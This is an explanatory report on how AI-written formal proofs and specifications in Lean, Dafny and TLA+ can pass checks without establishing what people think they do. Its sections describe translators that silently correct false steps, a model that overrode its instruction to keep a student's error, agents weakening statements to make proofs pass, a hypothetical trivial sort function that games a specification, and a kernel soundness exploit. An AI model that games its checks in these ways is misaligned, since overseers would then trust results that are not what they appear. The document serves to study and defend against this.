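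Lean's own conventions can also mislead people. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) discusses a textbook claim that any non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. A model translated "closed under inverses" to mean that whenever A is in the set, so is A⁻¹. Some matrices have no inverse, but Mathlib sets A⁻¹ to the zero matrix for them. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity, so the translated claim is false. Three human reviewers gave the translation scores of 10, 5 and 2, and one of the two models that also graded it gave it a 10.

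### False steps that become provable

Translation errors matter most when the original text is wrong and somebody is using Lean to find out. Take the step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". Adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9, so the right answer is 45 and the step is false. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave it to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, print the result:

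```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

In the original, x is a real number, about 1.46, but Kimina made it a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no x satisfies the assumption `h`. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a proof, but that proof is vacuous and would work just as well if the last number were 52 or 0. When Cornish and colleagues gave Kimina the correct step, with 45, it made x a real number.

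They call it "silent correction" when a translator turns a false input into a true formal statement. To measure it, they took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. GPT-5.2 altered each step slightly to make it false. Each system under test then translated both versions into Lean, and a separate model tried to prove each translation and also its negation. If the translator is faithful, the original should be provable and the altered version refutable. If the altered version is provable, the translator has removed the error.

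This design works without human-written translations, but only if the altered steps are false. Three models classified 97.8% of them as false, and people who checked a sample agreed with the verdicts about 96% of the time. The test can only establish a minimum rate of unfaithfulness, because the prover misses some proofs and some unfaithful translations can pass. For example, a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

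Cornish and colleagues tested four small models trained specifically for translation and four large general-purpose ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four specialised models silently corrected many wrong steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did this the most on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think training is the likely cause, since these models learn to produce Lean that can be proved. The general-purpose models did it much less, but they are also far larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training.

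Compiler feedback can have the same effect without any special training. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose and multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match, which Lean won't compile. The model had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but it fixed the slip after getting an error message, so the student would not learn about the mistake from Lean.

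### How often translations are wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested eight translation systems on 227 statements from university textbooks to measure how much the compile rate overstates success. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two models from different companies both classified it as having the same meaning as the original. In a random sample, the results of this rule matched the majority verdict of human reviewers 91.5% of the time. The rule seldom accepted bad translations but rejected some good ones.

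Their own system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could read Lean's error messages, search for definitions, and ask a specialised model for a first draft. It got 87.2% of the statements to compile, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 89.5% and 60.5%, the figures that Tolmach and Klaus quote.) People then reviewed all 67 translations that had compiled but been rejected, and confirmed real errors in 54 of them, more than a quarter of everything that compiled. *Aria*, another translation agent, had a similar gap on a different benchmark, where 91.6% of its translations compiled and 68.5% were correct.

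Zhang and colleagues also switched the agent's tools on and off, which shows where the bad translations came from:

| GPT-5.2 with | Compiled, of 227 | Judged faithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | 54 | 45 |
| Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 |
| Error messages and search | 189 | 132 |
| Error messages, search and first drafts | 198 | 131 |

When the model was given Lean's error messages, 149 more statements compiled, but only 82 more were faithful. The messages identify problems in the Lean code, not changes in meaning, and deleting an awkward condition is one way to remove an error. The judges accepted 83% of the agent's translations when it finished in one or two steps, but only 11.5% when it took 19 or more. Harder statements need more steps, which must account for some of that difference.

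The repair loop that works so well for proofs is therefore riskier for statements, where a bad repair may compile perfectly.

These figures are already out of date for the best models. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools and with one try each. Of their translations, 94.3% and 96.0% compiled, respectively, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each model. Other models then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and found that only 4 were real errors. They attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge, and some to textbook statements that were false or ambiguous as written.

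That review isn't conclusive. Opus 5.5 did the first stage of it and so graded its own work. On translations that people had already labelled, the same procedure missed about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training. But some evidence against GPT-5.2 as a judge doesn't depend on a reviewer, since it gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proves equivalent.

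A simple calculation explains why a judge becomes less useful as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of good ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}$$

Suppose m and f are both 10%. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, the figure drops to 8%, so anyone who investigates the rejections will spend most of their time on correct translations.

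The errors that remain can be subtle. In the clearest example, Opus 5.5 was translating a theorem that counts the groups of a certain kind with n elements. A group is a set with a rule for combining its members, and two groups count as the same if one is a relabelling of the other. Opus set up all the possible rules correctly. But when the groups were compared, Lean used a default rule instead, so they all looked the same and the count was always 1, whereas the theorem gives 2 when n is 4. To spot this error, a reader has to know which rule Lean uses when the code doesn't name one.

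### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

Textbook exercises are short, and Mathlib usually has the definitions they need. In research, the definitions may be new. Feng and colleagues built their benchmark of 460 statements around this problem, with each phrase of a statement linked to the part of the Lean code that expresses it.

The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case. Simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem is that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. This takes one sentence in English, but stating it in Lean requires first defining every family and every exception, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups.

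Axiom took the statement for its formal proof from Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from that library. Only the roughly 5,600 lines that contain the definitions affect what the theorem means. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is some evidence, because if a slip in the code for one sporadic group had produced some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. But this works only for mistakes that make the list too short. If a definition is so broad that it lets in groups that don't belong, the theorem gets easier and can still be proved. A family defined so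 loosely that it included every simple group would make the theorem trivial.

An unproved conjecture gives even less reassurance that its formal statement is correct. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. If a model one day proves that statement, people will have to read the definitions in that code to know what it has proved.

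Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem at all, as with about 38 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release. Buzzard's example is a paper that claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive but which isn't the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that it was, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that the code covers the headline result. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished.

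### A correct theorem with a different proof

The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is about the proof, not the statement. OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical language together with a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that they don't match.

Their simplest example of the problem has nothing to do with fluids. The claim is that

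$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

which is true. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the argument in Lean. The factorisation can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean check as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

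Something similar happened on a larger scale with Navier–Stokes, although Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that any step in OpenAI's paper is wrong. One mismatch concerns an equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined), where N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction. The paper bounds φ and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5:

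$$\text{Paper: } \|\varphi\|_m \le C_m \|F\|_{m+4} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|\varphi\|_m \le K_m \|F\|_{m+5}$$

Both arguments break F into waves of different frequencies k and add up their effects. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). The product of these factors is |k|^−3, and in two dimensions the sum of such terms is finite. The Lean proof uses |k|^−4 instead, which requires F to have one more bounded derivative.

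The Lean bound is weaker because it requires more of F. This doesn't affect the theorem, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order, and the kernel has confirmed that the bounds in the Lean proof are enough to prove the conclusion.

The second mismatch is more substantial and concerns a bound on the effect of pressure, which is one step in showing that two solutions must be the same. The Lean proof uses different inequalities to reach a different bound, which includes a quantity absent from the paper's bound. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the two bounds are not easy to compare.

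They explain that this happens because a model that has to turn a written proof into Lean uses the text as a guide and revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that procedure checks whether the reasoning still matches the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from that proof.

A Lean proof of a faithful statement establishes the theorem by whatever route it takes, so none of this matters to the theorem's truth. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, writing that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", but they object to people treating the code as a check on the paper.

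Both points are right, and which one matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only wants to know whether a fluid's motion can break down has no reason to care whether the bound is m + 4 or m + 5. But mathematicians also read proofs for ideas and reuse the intermediate results. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but struggle to learn anything from the 166-page paper. A mathematician who reuses the paper's m + 4 bound can't rely on the Lean check to support it.

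Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No computer program can solve the halting problem for all programs, so no automatic translator can always be right. This implies very little about how often a good translator will be wrong, because a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases, as when people prove that a particular program stops. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 suggest that good translators may now seldom be wrong, at least on textbook statements.

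The reply does depend on OpenAI's final statement being faithful, and that statement is much longer than Fermat's. It has to define the equations, what counts as a smooth solution, and what it means for one to break down. Readers can compare it with Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, which gives separate Lean versions of the four statements that the prize problem allows. Two of them assert that smooth solutions always exist, and the other two that a solution can break down.

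In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI's model changed the argument, but the result was still a valid proof of the theorem. Kimina's translation changed the type of x, which was part of the statement, so the result proved nothing about the original claim.

### What should the program do?

Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem means, even if it is hard to write down formally, but with software there may be no agreed statement to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. One could prove that it never misuses memory, that items come out in the order they went in, or that one stalled part can't hold up all the others. These are different theorems, and somebody has to choose which to prove.

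Even a simple function leaves room for mistakes. Vempaty and colleagues use the task of returning the largest number in a list. Here is a version of their example in Dafny:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{ r := 0; }
```

A predicate is a condition that is either true or false. The name of the one in this postcondition suggests a stricter condition, but it requires only that the result isn't negative. Dafny therefore accepts the method, even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

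A proper specification needs two conditions. The result must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger:

```
r in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
```

Neither half is enough by itself. With only the first, a program could return 5, the first number in the list, and with only the second, it could return 15, the sum of the numbers. The specification also needs a precondition that the list isn't empty, because an empty list has no largest number and no program could meet the postcondition. A precondition can also be too strict. If it required the list to have fewer than zero items, Dafny would accept any code, because no list could meet that requirement. The proof would be vacuous, like the one about 3^x.

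### Verified, but against what?

Vempaty and colleagues wanted to know how much "verified" means when a model writes both the specification and the code. They started with a method other researchers published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks.

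Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that mentioned a predicate or function from the specification. On two harder sets of problems, 2.7% and 2.3% had such a postcondition.

The cause was probably the example in the prompt, which the model copied. It showed a method without a postcondition, followed by a list of expected results, such as the right answer for a particular input. Dafny assumes that those expectations hold while it verifies the program, and tests them only when the program runs. It still proves some useful things, such as that the program terminates, but not that the answers are right. The evidence that most of them were right comes from HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of all the programs passed.

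Vempaty and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the 1.9%, because their check only looks for the name of the separate specification. A postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` fails the check even though it may describe exactly what a function should do. A predicate that is always true would pass. A missing reference therefore doesn't prove that a specification is empty, and the 94.7% with no postcondition is more informative.

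They then applied the check to their own pipeline, the one with seven agents. An early audit had found that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted didn't refer to the specification. The pipeline now rejects such components, so every verified component passes the check. That still left wrong programs:

| Problems | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
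| VeriContest's LeetCode problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

If a program meets its specification and still gives wrong answers, the specification is the first thing to suspect, but Vempaty and colleagues point out that it isn't the only possible cause. An error in the conversion to Rust, in the code around the program or in the tests would look the same.

On the LeetCode problems, 1,316 of the verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of those (41%) also passed VeriContest's check of the specification itself. By that standard, most of the programs that worked had been verified against a faulty specification. The check is strict, because it rejects a sensible precondition if it isn't equivalent to an expert's.

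Tolmach and Klaus cite another study, which found three kinds of error in specifications that models wrote for the Rust verifier Verus. Some specifications left out an assumption about the input, as if the maximum function had to work on an empty list. Some accepted wrong outputs, as `r >= 0` does. Others rejected correct outputs, as a specification would if it required every number in the list to be strictly smaller than the result. Models that judged these specifications missed a quarter of the failures. With the newest translators, GPT-5.2 mostly made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct translations, so a model's approvals and rejections both need checking.

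Of the three kinds of error, accepting wrong outputs does the most damage, because it makes the proof easier. A specification that rejects correct outputs, or omits the case of an empty list, will usually make the proof fail, and somebody will look into it. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. AlphaProof Code and Prove2Me prevent this by locking the statement before proving starts, but the locked statement can still be wrong.

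People write bad specifications too. The faulty ones in CLEVER and PutnamBench had been public for some time, and they were discovered largely because agents tried to prove things about them. A specification that a model writes for a new program doesn't get that scrutiny unless someone arranges it.

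## Does the proof apply to the program that runs?

A correct specification helps only if the proof is about the program people run. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts produced 16 code changes that fixed bugs. In a run like this, the proofs are about a formal model, which is Claude's own description of the code. If Claude's model of a TypeScript program leaves out what the program does after an error, the proofs can still succeed.

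A mismatch between the formal model and the code matters less to someone looking for bugs. If a failed proof leads them to a fault in the code, the fault is real however poor the model was. But a successful proof applies to the code only if the model matches it.

### Models from the textbook

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) built *SysMoBench* to measure how well formal models match the code of eleven real systems, from a simple lock in an operating system to distributed databases. A TLA+ model consists of variables, their starting values and a list of actions, each of which changes the variables in one step. A tool called TLC explores the states these actions can reach and checks whether a given invariant holds in all of them. The benchmark grades a formal model on its syntax, whether TLC can run it, whether it conforms to the system's code, and whether it satisfies the invariants experts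 expect.

The team measures conformance by adding logging to the real system and running it. In the current version, they cut the log into small pieces, each containing an action and the states before and after it. TLC then checks whether the same action in the formal model can make the same change.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports that recent language models working without an agent's tools scored near 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The team had noticed the problem when it asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database whose servers use the Raft protocol to agree on the order of updates. Claude's answer passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd.

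Claude Sonnet's formal model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs, had subtler faults. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, and each server records the others' votes in a table, where a server's new vote overwrites its old one. Sonnet's model added votes to a set and never removed any. Suppose there are five servers, so three votes make a majority. Server 1 votes for A and then switches to B, while servers 2 and 3 vote for A. The real table has two votes for A, but the set has three, so the formal model can elect a leader that ZooKeeper would not.

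The second fault had the opposite effect. When a ZooKeeper server in election round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and then processes the message. Sonnet's model required the server to be in round 2 already, so a server in round 1 could never process the message. TLC can miss bugs with a model like this, because it never examines the states after the missing step.

Agents do better. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reached 70% conformance on five other systems, and 75% with the standard TLA+ tools. The team's own agent, Specula, reached 100% by repeatedly comparing its formal models with logs of the real code. Many of the people who built the agent also built the benchmark.

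### Comparing runs

A score of 100% means that the formal model can reproduce the recorded steps, which is weaker than a proof that the model matches the code. The logs may miss whole parts of the program. In one run that SIGOPS describes, the system never used a particular kind of lock, so the logs had nothing to compare with the model's action for that lock.

A formal model can also match the recorded runs because it allows too much. In Specula's work on the database Kudu, the agent needed a server in its formal model to accept some new log entries. It made the server overwrite the rest of its log every time, although the real code does this only when the entries conflict. The model fitted all the recorded runs, but it now let a delayed message erase an entry that the servers had already committed. TLC found the mistake when it checked the rule that no two servers may commit different entries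 at the same position. Cheng and colleagues report that Specula had to repair its first formal model of each of the 48 systems they tried.

Differential fuzzing applies the same idea to programs that turn an input into an output. If the formal model can run, a tester generates inputs, runs both the formal model and the program on each one, and compares the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend it as a low-effort way to catch some translation errors, though it can't prove that the formal model and the program always agree.

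Random testing can miss a mismatch between a formal model and the program that runs. For example, an absolute-value function modelled with integers of any size differs from its 32-bit implementation only at the lowest 32-bit value, which random inputs will rarely hit. A well-designed fuzzer would try extreme values first, but not every mismatch occurs at an obvious extreme.

### Proving the connection

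Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator based on a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each construct in the programming language does. Such a translator has a fixed rule for each kind of construct, such as a loop or an assignment, whereas a language model may translate the same construct differently each time. To prove the translator correct, one shows that each rule preserves meaning and then argues by induction that if the translations of two statements are right, so is the translation of one followed by the other. Correcting a faulty rule also corrects the translation of every program that used it.

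A language model can still do the translating if it also proves that each translation is correct. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean, each with a machine-checked proof that the translation is correct. Models did 97% of the statements on their own. People then solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. Software generated the correctness conditions, so nobody had to decide case by case what counted as a correct translation. Generating those conditions is easier for two proof assistants with similar logics than for TypeScript and Lean.

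For a concurrent design, a deliberately simplified formal model may be more useful than a line-by-line translation. The link is then a refinement proof, like the ones that connect seL4's layers. One chooses a function α that turns each state s of the real program into a state of the formal model, and proves that

$$s \to s' \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(s) \to \alpha(s') \;\text{ or }\; \alpha(s) = \alpha(s')$$

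This condition means that whenever the program takes a step, the formal model can take a matching step or stay where it is. Sonnet's ZooKeeper model would fail it. When server 1 switches its vote from A to B, α maps the real table to {(1, A)} before the step and {(1, B)} after it. The formal model can only go from {(1, A)} to {(1, A), (1, B)}, so the proof cannot continue until someone corrects the model.

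The choice of α needs review too. If α turned every state into the same one, the proof would always succeed, whether or not the program was correct. SysMoBench has a milder version of this problem, because it sometimes summarises a server's log by its length and last entry, which hides a wrong entry in the middle.

Both mechanical translation and refinement usually stop at the source code. People still have to trust the semantics and the compiler.

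### The case of lean-zip

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a program and its proof can be written in the same language, with no separate formal model to compare with the program. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decompressor for the Zstandard format. One line reads the first byte of a block. In C, that line could read stray memory if the block were empty. In Lean, it includes a short proof that this type of block always contains exactly one byte.

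The best-known example is lean-zip. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean's development, had Claude convert the widely used C compression library zlib into Lean. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the work at about 660 Claude Code sessions. According to de Moura, Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's test suite, and then proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still under way in February. The main theorem is that for any data d of less than a gigabyte and any compression level ℓ,

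$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

De Moura explains that the size limit exists only because Claude's proof needed a bound on the number of steps. In a version shown in slides from June (Lean, 2026), the caller chooses the limit.

The theorem is about Lean functions. Nobody has proved that they behave like the C library, and the evidence that they do comes from the test suite. As the Mastodon user t0yv0 pointed out in March, people still use the C library. Even the lean-zip package offers bindings to it, and a programmer who chooses them gets no benefit from the proof.

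### What the bug hunt found

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which Claude attacked lean-zip. Claude received the code without its theorems, documentation or C bindings, so that it would not give up on learning that the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105 million runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it.

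The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime asked for 24 + n bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine this sum wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for the largest possible n

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by declaring an enormous size for its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. Lean's release notes (2026) for 14 April describe a fix that makes the program report that it is out of memory instead.

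The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. This code tried to reserve as much memory as the file's declared size without checking that size, so a tiny file could crash it. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the declared size with the size of the file.

The theorem remains true of the mathematical functions despite both bugs, neither of which involved Lean's kernel. But because of the runtime bug, what is proved about those functions may not hold for the compiled program.

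Commenters in the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) called the title clickbait, because the hunt had found nothing wrong with the parts Lean had proved. Elsewhere on Hacker News, someone replied that lean-zip was a verified compression tool and had bugs. The two sides mean different things by "this program". The proof still holds, but the bugs count against how de Moura (2026) described the work. In *Lean*, a set of slides from March, de Moura had written that the AI "proved that the code is correct" and added "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." A listener could reasonably have taken that to include opening a ZIP file.

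Even with a perfect runtime, the proof would not cover every input. One commenter noted that the theorem applies only to data the compressor has produced, while a real decompressor also receives damaged and malicious files.

The bug hunt is also weak evidence for the theorem, because it targeted crashes and memory errors, which Lean's type system largely prevents even without a theorem about compression. Random testing of the CompCert compiler in 2011 is more informative, because it found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

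De Moura also argues that most bugs today are at the boundaries between components, and that verified components fit together safely if each has a proof against a shared specification. Lean-zip's runtime bug was at such a boundary, since the archive code passed the runtime a number it couldn't handle. Neither part had a proof, so the bug doesn't refute his argument, but it does show how much has to be verified before the argument applies.

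### Proving things about the binary

A proof about the compiled program covers whatever the compiler, the runtime and the libraries put into it. An attempt to prove that the compiled lean-zip never writes outside its memory would have failed at the faulty addition. This is the main argument for working on binaries, as the RISC-V and Signal projects do.

zkSecurity gives a small example, a piece of machine code that adds two 256-bit numbers on a stack. The theorem describes the memory before and after: the number b becomes a + b, and the stack pointer moves by 32 bytes, the size of one number. The proof takes 20 lines of Lean. The same post names verified compilers as another route.

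A binary-level proof still depends on a model of the machine. It also applies to only one binary, so a new compiler version or a different processor requires a new proof. These proofs can be hard to scale. In July, the Zstandard decompressor's developer tried to prove that fast ARM assembly matched Lean functions, so that models could optimise the assembly without introducing bugs. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the developer nor several language models could get any further. Expert teams have since done so in the larger binary projects of the autumn.

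### Timing, memory, hardware and speed

Most specifications cover what a program computes but not how fast it runs. The Zstandard decompressor in Lean was ten times slower than the standard tool. ImperialViolet explains that Lean can change an array in place only if nothing else refers to it, and otherwise has to copy it. If a small edit leaves a stray reference that forces a copy at every change, making a million changes to a million-item array means copying about 10¹² items. The result is the same, so every theorem about it still holds. One commenter on Hacker News notes that proofs can cover how the running time grows with the input, and benchmarks can cover the rest.

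Running time can also leak secrets. Suppose a program compares a guess with a 16-byte secret and stops at the first wrong byte. A correct first byte makes it run slightly longer, so an attacker who can measure the difference can find the bytes one at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Without the leak, there would be 256¹⁶ possibilities to try. The leaky program still meets a specification that requires only the right yes-or-no answer. De Moura points out that a proof can rule out such leaks, but the proof needs a description of the program that includes its branches and memory accesses.

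Proofs also often omit memory limits. The *lean-zip* documentation by kim-em warns that its streaming functions don't limit their output, so a program that decompresses untrusted data has to track the output size itself. The June version of the theorem guarantees success when the original data fits within the caller's limit, but doesn't guarantee that the program refuses anything larger.

Most proofs, including seL4's, also assume that the hardware works correctly. One Hacker News commenter expects attackers to rely more on hardware quirks as verified software spreads.

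Another suggests that verification tools should turn a proof's assumptions into checks that run with the program, so that operators can see when the proof no longer applies. This would work for an assumption such as "the input is smaller than a gigabyte", but a program can't reliably detect that its own processor is faulty.

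## How should an AI-written proof be checked before anyone relies on it?

In a November 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to answer before accepting a theorem as correct because Lean checked it. He thinks they matter most when a model wrote the code.

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
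4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Even compiling the code can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his computer quickly ran out of memory, and he told the company he couldn't make any claims about the work until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. For many papers in OpenAI's October release, nobody has yet answered all four questions, though Buzzard has no reason to expect any of the tests to fail.

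Software can do most of this work, but it can't settle whether the statement is the right one. Suppose a company wants a verified sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in order. A model could submit this Lean file:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no item is greater than any item after it. The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no items to be out of order, so `List.Pairwise.nil` proves the theorem in one step.

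### Is the proof genuine?

Building a Lean project runs code included in the project, so the build should run in a sandbox. The build fails if Lean rejects a step, but a gap marked `sorry` only produces a warning. The sorting file builds with at most a warning that the function never uses `xs`.

A failed build doesn't always mean a bad proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's check of its own 26 Lean files, using Buzzard's questions. The site was written by instances of a language model. Two of the files no longer compiled under the current version of Lean, although their theorems were fine. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified which Lean version to use.

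The next step is to list the axioms the proof depends on, with the command `#print axioms sort_sorted`. According to Lean's reference manual, the editor shows check marks beside a theorem even if a lemma it depends on contains `sorry`. The list reveals any such `sorry`, and should contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. For the sorting theorem it is empty. Verus has a similar check, the `--no-cheating` flag, which Xie and colleagues used to ban `assume` and any instruction to trust a function without verifying its body.

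Lean code can also add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. To catch this, the tool lean4checker reads the compiled files and replays the proofs through the kernel. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* describes seven small test files, most of them designed to mislead. One skipped the kernel and built without errors, and only the replay rejected it.

But lean4checker assumes that the compiled files are well formed. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson (2026) used a metaprogram to pass off a negative number, −4,294,967,296, as a natural number. Lean then "proved" that this number was neither greater than 2⁶³ − 1 nor less than or equal to it. Hanson derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction. The axiom list showed only one of the three standard axioms, and lean4checker accepted the proof.

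Comparator exports the proof as text and reads it back. The bad number became an ordinary positive one in the text, so the proof failed.

Comparator also answers Buzzard's third question, whether the code proves the theorem as stated. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page on Lean's package index, explains that it needs two files. The person who wants the theorem writes a challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover supplies a solution file. Comparator then takes these steps:

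1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports them as text.
2. It checks that the statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both.
3. It checks that the solution uses only permitted axioms.
4. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through nanoda as well.

The comparison in step 2 would catch a solution that redefined `≤` to hold between any two numbers. The check is reliable only if the user has not already compiled the solution on the same machine, because hostile code could have altered the challenge file. Lean's manual recommends comparator for every AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed.

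The sorting file can pass comparator too. The company wants the model to write the function, so its challenge file has to leave `sort` open:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := sorry

theorem sort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := sorry
```

In Comparator's terms, the first `sorry` is a definition hole. Comparator checks that the solution fills the hole with a function of the right name and type, and that the theorem holds for that function. The function that returns an empty list meets both conditions. According to Reservoir, solvers can game many such challenges. In its example, the solver must say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by defining a statement P equivalent to it. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial. The documentation therefore requires a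 further check, possibly by a person, whenever a solution fills a definition hole.

### More kernels

Buzzard's last question is about soundness bugs. The usual defence is to check the proof with other kernels too, which has become much easier since the summer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that exports a whole project and checks it with the official kernel and four others.

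One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent. The proof doesn't cover faults in the Lean compiler and runtime, which con-leche depends on. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same faults as Lean's.

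This is slightly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. A bug in that kernel would undermine con-leche only if the proof relied on the bug.

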